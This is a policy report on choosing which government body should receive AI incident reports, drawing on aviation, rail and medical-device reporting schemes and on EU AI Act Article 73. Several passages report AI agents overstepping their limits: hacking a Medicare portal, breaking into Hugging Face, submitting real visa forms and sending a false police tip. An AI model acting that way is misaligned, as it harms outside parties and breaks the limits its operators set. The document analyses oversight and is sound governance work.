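# Choosing which government body should receive AI incident reports

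## What is an AI incident report, and why does it matter who receives it?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or nearly did, and an AI incident report is a notice of that event to a government body. It may come from the company that trained the system, a business that uses it, or a person it hurt. Airlines, hospitals and makers of medical devices already have to report certain accidents, and much of the thinking about AI reports draws on their experience. AI incident reporting is still new. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers 24 countries, and fewer than 30% of them had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses as of August 2026.

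Legislators who require incident reports also have to choose who receives them, and their choices have been very different. In California, developers report to the state's disaster office, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks in many sectors) report to the European Commission's AI Office. Much of what happens next depends on the staff, legal powers and working hours of the receiving body, the government organisation that gets a report first.

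### The vocabulary

Specialists disagree about what counts as an "incident". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews nine safety-critical US industries, includes both harm events, such as an AI system accidentally deleting a company's code, and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts only actual harm as an "AI incident" and calls potential harm an "AI hazard" in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). Wei and Heim use "hazard" more narrowly, for a dangerous condition in a system. A test environment with an unnoticed route to the live internet would be a hazard in this sense even if no AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) ever found the route.

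*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found the same disagreement in the law. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. Under SB 53, California's law on the developers of the most capable models, a "critical safety incident" also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if no one has been harmed yet.

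Two officials could correctly classify the same event differently if they define an AI incident differently, as a case from 2026 shows. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Measured by harm, this was a near miss. But it looks like a full incident under *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the US standards institute (NIST), the electronic intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). Under that guidance, an agent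 causes a control incident when it does something significant that nobody told it to do and so breaches the limits its operator set, whether or not an outsider suffers. The guidance defines a "near-miss" as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable risk of one.

Some reports are mandatory. Airlines must notify the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), of certain accidents and collisions. Others are voluntary. A pilot who makes a mistake that hurts nobody may describe it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. A mandatory scheme needs a reporting threshold, the legal test for whether an event must be reported. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold, although OpenAI did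 notify the EU, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI.

Referral means passing a report from the receiving body to another body that can act on it. For example, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center gives callers a single point of contact, then sends reports of railway accidents to the railway regulator and reports of ecological damage to the Environmental Protection Agency.

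### The life of a report

Before a report can do any good, someone has to notice the event, decide to report it and file the report. An official then has to read it, rank it against others, and act on it, refer it or shelve it. The choice of receiving body has little effect on whether someone notices the event, but it affects each later step a good deal. These steps are unusually easy to trace for a breach of an Australian government website, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from those messages.

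On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost two months later, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. Hoefer describes a similar delay at Anthropic, which detected only in late September that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Automated monitoring helps, but Yan and colleagues (2025, cited by Sidhu and colleagues) found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

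When an AI runs on someone's own computer, there may be no company monitoring it. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available local models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If such a worm were released, the first person to notice it might well be a victim, who would need to know where to report it.

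A company then decides whether to report. If the law clearly requires a report and the event meets the threshold, it has to. Companies read thresholds closely. Kesari (2023), whose results Wei and Heim discuss, found that where state law exempted breaches of encrypted data, firms did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Where the law is silent or vague, who receives the report matters more. A candid report describes what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer points out that this could be as useful to a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company may write more freely to a body that cannot fine it.

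On 10 September, four weeks after documenting the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) treats this as a failing on the company's part, and OpenAI has apologised for its handling of the case. But the choice of address is also to be expected where no law names a body to receive AI incident reports. People report to whoever is nearest, as a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim illustrates. Of consumers who reported a product problem, 81% went to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency.

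The email reached Services Australia at 2.42 on a Thursday morning. The agency's cybersecurity team found it almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon, during a "daily sweep" of the inbox. The agency's security operations centre works around the clock, so staff were on duty and the delay came from the choice of inbox. The cybersecurity team began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday.

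How a reader ranks a report depends on what they think it is about. OpenAI had described a "security vulnerability", and a cybersecurity team properly asked whether the vulnerability was real and how to fix it. Staff at an AI safety institute, a government technical body that tests advanced AI, would probably have asked why the agent attacked the portal and whether other agents had done the same elsewhere. Both readings were correct. The October guidance distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system causes the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or the information on it is at risk, and one event can be both. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation by two officials of the US standards institute NIST, similarly separates attacks on AI, such as poisoned training data, from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction. A body with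 expertise in only one kind of incident will tend to rank reports of the other kind badly.

Services Australia could repair its own portal, and began to, but it does not regulate AI companies. The National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the Prime Minister's office had a wider view, but they did not know about the incident until nine days after OpenAI's email. The October guidance lists "Coordinate with Affected Parties" and "Notify Government" as separate practices. Here the affected party was part of the government, and a single email had to serve both purposes.

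Even if a report reaches the right office, officials who understand it may have no procedure for doing much with it. GovAI notes that the EU's rules, for example, require neither an independent outside investigation of an incident nor routine sharing of lessons between developers.

### Three uses, three kinds of body

Part of the difficulty is that governments want reports for three different purposes. Emergency response means containing harm that is still under way. Enforcement means finding out whether a company broke the law and penalising it if so. Learning means finding recurring causes so that developers can remove them.

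Emergency response needs speed most, but also staff on duty at night and the authority to send someone. SB 53 reflects this. As Sidhu and colleagues summarize it, developers must report a danger of imminent death or serious injury to "an appropriate authority" within 24 hours, while ordinary reports go to Cal OES within 15 days. The developer has to work out which authority is appropriate. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, warns against assuming that a reporting mandate can substitute for the capacity to respond, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Its members have an obvious interest in longer deadlines, but the point about analysis is fair. Wei and Heim suggest addressing it with a brief notice soon after discovery, followed by the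 details and findings.

For enforcement, the speed of reporting matters less than the receiving body's legal power. The body must be able to demand documents, and the company must believe that it will use them. Some evidence suggests that reporting to a body with such power changes companies' behaviour. Kesari found that laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Wei and Heim suggest that the duty to report may have deterred unsafe practices. The finding concerns data breaches, and nobody yet knows whether it carries over to AI.

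Learning from incidents takes many reports, and most incidents hurt nobody. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A body that receives reports only of disasters will see too few cases to find a pattern. NASA's aviation reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim attribute part of its success to NASA not regulating airlines. They also found that systems designed for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals often call for opposite designs.

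The Medicare breach created all of these needs at once. Someone had to close the security hole, ask why OpenAI took four weeks to write, and compare the agent's behaviour with the Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications. Services Australia was well placed to do only the first of these jobs.

### The candidates

Eight kinds of government body could plausibly receive AI incident reports, and most already receive other reports. Cal OES, for instance, handles earthquakes, floods and hazardous spills. In the United States, most of these bodies rely on voluntary reports or on reporting duties that lawmakers wrote for other technologies, because no federal law clearly requires companies to report an AI agent's breakout, according to Fischer and Presta. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, is also due to receive mandatory reports of cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, but key details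 of that rule were still uncertain in late September 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

| Type of body | Example | Reports it gets today |
|---|---|---|
| Sectoral regulator (oversees one industry) | US Food and Drug Administration | Mandatory reports of medical device malfunctions |
| Central AI agency (oversees AI across sectors) | EU AI Office | Serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models |
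| Emergency management office | Cal OES | Critical safety incidents under SB 53 |
| AI safety institute | NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Voluntary notices of control incidents and near misses |
| Cybersecurity agency | CISA | Voluntary notices of control incidents and near misses |
| National security body | US National Security Agency | Voluntary notices of control incidents and near misses |
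| Consumer protection agency | US Federal Trade Commission | Complaints from consumers, with no duty specific to AI |
| Attorney general | US state attorneys general | Data breach notices under state laws |

The three American bodies that share the voluntary notices may soon not be the only ones to receive them. In October 2026, Hoefer reports, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to work out how AI companies should alert federal officials to breaches, hacks and other incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from early November, still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

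## What must a body have to make use of a report?

A receiving body needs a legal mandate that covers the subject of the report, staff who can understand it, and some power over the company concerned. It must act fast enough for the harm in question and keep secrets, and people who know about incidents must trust it enough to report them. Few bodies meet all of these requirements. The requirements can also conflict, since a company would rather not confide in a body that can fine it.

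### Six tests

A body's mandate fits a report if the law assigns the report's subject to that body. A poor fit is easy to miss because the report is still numbered and filed. Wei and Heim found that most systems for reporting safety incidents don't cover harms to people's rights, such as breaches of civil liberties, perhaps because people rather than technical systems used to cause such harms. Someone whom an AI system wrongly flagged as a fraudster could write to a safety body and get no help. The remedy need not be a new agency. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that existing regulators may already have the authority to deal with risks that reports reveal. Checking that authority against the reports would also show legislators where regulators lack it.

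Technical expertise is scarcer in AI than in older industries. Wei and Heim note that specialists have not yet agreed on how to classify or investigate AI incidents. A body without expertise is likely to close cases too early. Companies can often patch a security hole, but unsafe behaviour in the model itself is harder to correct. An official who treats an incident as a software bug may be satisfied once the company has repaired the damaged system, even though the model still behaves the same way for other customers. The body also needs enough experts, because if the reporting threshold is very low, even excellent staff will receive more reports than they can handle.

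A body without enforcement powers, such as the power to demand documents, order a company to withdraw a product, or fine it, depends on the company's goodwill. Even with these powers, it can still fail if its demands are vague. Wei and Heim describe a period when the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had not made clear which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over. Carmakers denied that defects existed or that the problems were related to safety, and they replied in confusing language. One later issued a recall for the same problems the regulator had identified.

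A body is too slow if the harm is over before anyone reads the report. An inbox that staff check once a day, like the one in the Medicare case, may be of little use when an AI agent is still moving through a hospital's network. A report about a recurring near miss can wait longer, though not indefinitely.

Reports may contain trade secrets, the names of employees or instructions that an attacker could follow. Wei and Heim point out that sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning, but sharing information about security vulnerabilities is risky. A receiving body therefore has to publish some of what it knows and keep the rest confidential, and it can disclose too much or too little. Companies also worry that their reports will be used in court, and some deliberately keep fewer records as a result. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would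 be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from discovery in lawsuits.

A legislature can give a body a mandate, money and powers, but it cannot make people trust that body. A body that receives no reports will find it hard to tell whether nothing has gone wrong or people are afraid to report. Some people fear being identified even when a scheme is anonymous. A legal duty to report solves only part of the problem, because a company that distrusts the body can comply with a short, uninformative report.

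### Regulators and non-regulators as receivers

Much of the evidence on how these requirements interact comes from older industries. Wei and Heim reviewed the literature on nine industries with well-established reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They derived seven dimensions along which reporting systems differ, then used them to classify selected systems from these industries and looked for common practices. The table applies each dimension to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

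| Dimension | Options | In ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Anyone involved in aviation writes to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world), near miss or harm | Mainly hazards and near misses |
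| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| Action after the report | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and public disclosure, without names |

Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, and they chose industries where reporting was already robust, so their study is better evidence on how to design a reporting system than on whether to have one. It also leaves out security incidents, in which outsiders attack an AI system.

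Researchers have found that regulators usually run the mandatory reporting systems for companies. Regulators often take reports from the public as well, and some research suggests that this makes products safer, especially if the regulator can act on the reports. Agencies without regulatory powers mostly run voluntary systems that do not punish anyone, and they may find it easier to win trust. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, lets outside experts and interested parties take part in its investigations. Companies have a reason to take part because they gain access to information about the accident.

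Regulators may also have a motive not to ask for reports. A large number of incident reports can make a regulator look as if it has failed, and an agency that both promotes and oversees the industry has even more reason to avoid bad news. Wei and Heim think non-regulators are usually better insulated from this pressure.

Few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals require handling reports differently. Suppose an engineer notices that a model nearly deleted a customer's records. If the government wants to learn from the near miss, it should ask for an account of it, hide the engineer's name and promise not to punish anyone. If it wants to hold the company to account, it needs to know who was responsible and be able to question them later, which anonymity makes difficult or impossible. The engineer may well say nothing if they know that whoever reads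 the report can issue fines. Wei and Heim conclude that a government with both goals might need more than one system. US aviation already has several. The FAA receives mandatory reports, NASA receives confidential ones, and the FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

### NASA's two reporting schemes

ASRS grew out of a failure to share news of a near miss. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

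The FAA decided to create a confidential scheme for reporting aviation incidents. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, an account of the scheme's founding, explains that the FAA soon saw that people would not trust a scheme run by the agency that could penalise them, so it asked NASA to run it. NASA's analysts, who between them cover every branch of aviation, remove anything that could identify the reporter. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern a crime or an accident, and pilots who promptly report an inadvertent violation get some protection from penalties. Linda Connell, the scheme's director, told AOPA, an association of American pilots and aircraft owners, that it also helped that the legislation named NASA as the recipient, rather than an unspecified third party.

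NASA has received more than two million reports. In February 2026 alone it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. That month it issued 36 alerts to organisations that could act on a hazard, or roughly one for every 250 reports. This ratio gives some idea of how much a body has to read to find the few cases that need action.

NASA does not check whether the reports are true, and it cannot order anyone to fix anything. It has to refer problems to the FAA and others, so it depends on how well they respond. A regulator with the right mandate, expertise and powers may still not respond. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River near Washington, killing 67 people. Safety data had already shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, but the FAA did not analyse the problem well enough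 or act in time, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The FAA also did not act on recommendations from local air traffic controllers.

In 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroads, launched a similar scheme for rail workers, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). NASA has handled the reports since 2010. As in aviation, NASA removes the names, but it then sends each report to a peer review team at the railroad, where managers, union representatives and an FRA inspector look for the cause and propose a fix. By August 2022 only 23 of the nearly 800 US railroads had joined, including none of the seven largest freight railroads.

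Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), asked 14 railroads outside the scheme, including the seven largest, why they were not taking part. The sample was too small and selective to represent the industry. According to GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), ten of the 14 already had their own reporting systems. Six objected to the limits on disciplining workers, and three of them suspected workers would report mistakes just to escape punishment. Five thought the information came too late. NASA holds each report for at least 30 days to protect the reporter's identity, although it can warn a railroad sooner of an urgent danger. The crash of Flight 514 came only about 42 days after the near miss. Five railroads doubted the scheme was truly confidential, and one of the largest disliked having its regulator's inspector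 on the review team. The FRA and NASA said they knew of no breach of confidentiality.

The railroads that did join often received reports with little detail. One read simply, "I was speeding." Over one year, NASA needed to call back the workers behind about 73% of reports for more detail, and it succeeded in 60% of those cases. Some workers ignored the call because it came from an unknown number.

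In March 2023, all the largest freight railroads promised to join the Federal Railroad Administration's (FRA) program for reporting close calls. Only two of them, BNSF and Norfolk Southern, started even partial trials, Kelley (2025) reports, and railroads complained that the program was cumbersome and no better than their own. The FRA has since tried to make joining easier. Its April 2026 rule, *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors*, bars participating railroads from revoking an engineer's or conductor's certificate over a close call that the employee properly reported. Railroads used to need a waiver to offer this protection. But joining is still voluntary, and the FRA's *Participating Railroads* list, last updated in August 2026, has just 21 entries.

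This is a pity, because the scheme seems to help the railroads that join. An FRA analysis reported by CBS News found that accidents and incidents per million train miles had fallen by about 20% at participating railroads since they joined, compared with 3% at the others over the same period. But the railroads chose whether to take part, and those that did may have cared more about safety anyway, so the scheme may explain only part of the difference.

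One trial also shows that useful information may not spread even after a worker reports it. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers three terminals of a large freight railroad, each with its own review team. Workers there did not trust the promise of confidentiality. The evaluators suggest this may be partly because the railroad planned the trial for only one year and had previously dropped other safety initiatives after a year. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it at its own terminal. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not proposed a wider fix, either because it did not know the rest of the system well enough or because it had no authority there.

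NASA is as neutral in rail as it is in aviation, so something else must explain the difference. One likely reason is that pilots and rail workers fear different people. The FAA can take away a pilot's licence, and NASA stands between the two. Rail workers also have their employer to fear, and under C3RS the employer must sign an agreement before anyone can report, and its managers sit on the team that reads the reports. Requiring the employer's agreement doesn't necessarily prevent a programme from working. Airlines have signed up to a similar company-by-company programme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, and Amtrak's chief safety officer told GAO that the FAA had succeeded by offering airlines more enticing incentives than the FRA offers railroads.

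A government that gave AI reports to a neutral scientific agency would therefore copy only part of ASRS. It would still have to decide who promises not to punish companies, on what terms, and how to give companies a reason to take part. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary model will transfer easily, because AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share details of their models, the industry has almost no unions to help run such a scheme, and the harms spread across many sectors. They add that cooperation as close as the FAA's with airlines might raise fears that AI companies had captured their regulator. Confidentiality would be difficult too. A small freight railroad told GAO that with so few workers and incidents it could hardly keep reporters' identities secret. The few companies that train frontier models are in a similar position, since anyone who follows the news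 could guess, for example, which one had reported an agent's break-in at Hugging Face.

### An illustrative calculation

Each step in the life of a report depends on the one before, so the chances multiply:

chance of action = chance of being reported × chance of being understood × chance of being acted on or successfully referred

Trust and secrecy mainly affect the first of these, expertise the second, and mandate and powers the third. Suppose a regulator can impose fines but has hardly any AI engineers, while a technical institute has many engineers and no powers. Suppose also that companies are somewhat more willing to report to the institute. The numbers in the table are invented.

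| Invented example | Reported | Understood | Acted on or referred | Chance of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with powers but little expertise | 50% | 30% | 80% | 12% |
| Institute with expertise but no powers | 70% | 90% | 20% | 13% |
| Regulator after hiring engineers | 50% | 60% | 80% | 24% |
| Institute with a reliable route for referral | 70% | 90% | 60% | 38% |
| Institute after gaining the power to fine | 30% | 90% | 80% | 22% |

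The regulator and the institute start out about equally bad, for opposite reasons. The institute's 20% is the product of two probabilities, for instance a 50% chance that it sends the report to the right body and a 40% chance that this body then acts. Better engineers would hardly help the institute, because its total would rise only from 13% to 14% even if it understood every report. An agreement with a regulator that answers its referrals could triple the total.

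In the last row, the power to fine deters more than half of the reports, but the institute still does better than it did without powers. The new powers would do more harm than good only if reporting fell below about 18%, which a legal duty to report would make less likely. However, the formula gives every incident the same weight and counts an action that comes too late as a success. In an emergency, a low-scoring body with someone on duty at night may be more useful than a high-scoring one that is open only during office hours.

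## When should an existing sectoral regulator receive the report?

A sectoral regulator is the obvious body to receive reports when an AI system is part of a product it already regulates, such as a car or a medical scanner. It should usually get the report first if the harm falls in its field and the product's maker can fix the cause. This works much less well if the cause lies in a general-purpose model that companies in many industries have built on.

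Sectoral regulators understand the hazards in their field. Someone who has assessed mammography devices for years knows how often a good one misses a tumour and how a late diagnosis affects a patient, and may have the accuracy figures the maker submitted for approval. Few AI engineers have this knowledge. Regulators also tend to have recall or licensing powers and a working reporting system, and the hospitals and carmakers they oversee already know where to send reports.

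People who report to an existing sectoral regulator also don't need to know whether AI was to blame. A nurse who notices that an infusion pump has given the wrong dose can report a faulty pump. If AI incidents went to a separate body, she would first have to find out how the pump calculates doses.

### What happens after a report arrives

In the United States, medical device makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days, or within five working days if the hazard needs urgent correction. The FDA publishes the reports in a searchable database. It can ask makers for more information, inspect their premises and, as a last resort, order a recall. It rarely has to, because makers usually agree to a recall first. A recall of AI software may only involve updating it.

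In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. Within six weeks California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise had recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports.

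The regulators got results despite an incomplete report because they had other ways to learn what had happened and could punish the omission. A body that had only the report would have recorded an ordinary collision.

### Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, step by step

The EU also relies mainly on existing regulators. Article 73 of its AI Act covers two kinds of "high-risk" AI systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I). Others are used for listed sensitive purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring and running power grids (Annex III). The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* has the full text, with the Act's definitions filled in.

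The duty to report falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and sells it under its own name. The provider must report any serious incident, which means one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
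- serious harm to property or the environment.

The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, a national body that checks products on sale and can take dangerous ones off the market. If a product already has a regulator, that regulator is normally the market surveillance authority.

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach that harms people's collective interests in several countries. A provider that does not yet know enough can send an incomplete report first.

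The company must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters more for AI than for most products, because rushing out a new version of a model may destroy the evidence of what went wrong with the old one.

The authority has seven days after receiving the report to take appropriate measures. These can include recalls, withdrawals and sales bans, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client alert *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The authority must also notify the European Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it has acted, and must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights if the incident concerns those rights. A company that breaks the reporting rules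 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) appeared eight weeks late, with placeholders for some of the examples. The Commission interprets causation broadly. If a doctor misses an illness because an AI system wrongly classified the patient as low risk, the system has indirectly caused the harm. But an incident does not count if it stems from users' unexpected errors, so a provider might be able to blame the doctor.

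The Commission reads the rights category narrowly. A breach is reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights on a large scale, for example if a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. This is meant to spare authorities too many reports that need no action. As a result, a single person whom a system has treated unlawfully will usually have to file their own complaint.

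When an organisation that uses a high-risk system (a "deployer" in the Act) identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer must take over the provider's reporting duties.

### Where sector law takes over

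Many high-risk systems are already subject to other reporting laws. To avoid duplicate reports, Article 73 limits the duty to breaches of fundamental rights for medical devices and for Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent duties elsewhere. Article 73 does not cover some products at all. The table shows how the Commission's draft and the 2026 amendments to the Act together divide the reports.

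| AI system | Where reports of physical harm or disruption go | What goes in under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment software | Market surveillance authority | All serious incidents |
| Lift or toy | Market surveillance authority, possibly also under the product's own law | All serious incidents |
| Diagnostic tool | Medical device regulator | Rights breaches only |
| Software that runs a power or water network | Authorities for cybersecurity and critical services | Rights breaches only |
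| A bank's credit scoring | Financial regulator, for major IT failures | Rights breaches only |
| Car, aircraft or industrial machine | The product's own regulator | Nothing |

The narrowing does little harm for medical devices. EU device law has similar deadlines and, unlike Article 73, also covers near misses that might have led to death or serious harm. The Commission's first example of indirect harm is an AI system that misreads a medical image, leading a physician to a wrong diagnosis. In practice such a system will nearly always be a medical device, so its maker would report the harm under device law.

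Reporting rules in other sectors fit AI incidents less well. Legislators wrote the EU's cybersecurity and financial resilience laws largely for outages and attacks, so software that keeps running but gives bad answers may not trigger a report. Those laws also bind the grid operator or the bank, whereas Article 73 binds the company that made the AI system. If software from an outside supplier caused a lasting blackout, the grid operator would have to report it, but on the European Commission's reading the supplier, which knows the software best, might not. In the same draft, however, the Commission tells suppliers to treat an irreversible disruption of this kind as a serious incident. It has promised to explain later how the laws fit together.

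Industry would like sector law to take over more completely. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe, the medical technology trade association, complains that industrial AI secured an exemption in the 2026 negotiations and medical devices did not. The association had wanted a single route to compliance through medical device law, which would save its members money. They already have something close to this for reports of physical harm. But a single route could put at risk the separate report on fundamental rights, which device regulators have little experience of handling.

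### What the Digital Omnibus did to the dates

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). Most of the rest of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026.

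The amendment did not postpone Article 73, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so formally the article has applied since August. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply yet, so the reporting duty probably has little effect before December 2027. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2030.

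The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards that companies need. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels has only gained time. The lack of standards may justify delaying the design rules, but it is hardly a reason to delay reporting, because nobody needs a technical standard to report a death.

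The delay matters least where a sectoral regulator already receives reports, so patients and air passengers have the same protection as before. Job applicants have lost more, because no other EU law requires the maker of recruitment software to report that the software has been rejecting people because of their ethnicity.

### An AI tool that misses cancers

In this invented example, a hospital uses an AI tool to sort mammograms. Radiologists look closely at the scans it flags and only briefly at the rest. The maker states that the tool catches 90% of cancers. After a software update, the hospital screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. At the stated rate, the tool should miss six of them. Months later, as patients come back with symptoms, an audit finds that it missed 15, which means it caught only 75%.

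The fault could be found only by calculating the rate of missed cancers, because the tool was always going to miss some. All the legal deadlines start when the hospital or the maker becomes aware of the problem, so they may never start if the hospital doesn't audit its results.

Once the hospital knows, the news travels as follows.

| Step | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital tells the maker | As national rules require; from August 2028 also under the AI Act, within 24 hours on the Commission's reading | Within 10 working days if the tool may have contributed to a death or serious injury |
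| Hospital tells a regulator | As national rules require; from August 2028 also under the AI Act | The FDA, within 10 working days, if a patient may have died as a result |
| Maker tells a regulator | The national device regulator, within 15 days, or 10 if a patient died or unexpectedly became seriously worse | The FDA, within 30 days, or five working days if the hazard needs urgent correction |
| Maker reports a breach of rights | From August 2028, to an authority that each country chooses | No such duty |

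The last row would matter if, say, 12 of the 15 missed cancers were in black women, who made up a fifth of the patients. In the EU, the maker might then have to file two reports about the same fault, one on the harm to patients and one on discrimination. In the US, a patient who suspected discrimination could complain to the federal health department's civil rights office, but the maker would not have to tell that office anything.

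In both places the report reaches people who can act on it. A device regulator can compare the 75% with the 90% in the maker's documents, ask what changed in the update, and get the old version restored at every hospital that uses the tool, all without knowing why the new version is worse. These steps are probably enough if the maker trained the model itself.

### One fault, many regulators

The choice is harder when the maker built its product on someone else's model. Suppose a developer updates a general-purpose model, and the new version sometimes drops the word "not" when it summarises long documents. A hospital tool that summarises patient histories now records an allergy the patient does not have. A lender's software reads "not in arrears" as "in arrears", and an airline's maintenance assistant lists a part as replaced when it was not. The hospital's supplier reports to the device regulator,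 if its tool counts as a device, while the others report to the financial and aviation authorities. Each regulator asks the supplier to add a check to its product, then closes the case.

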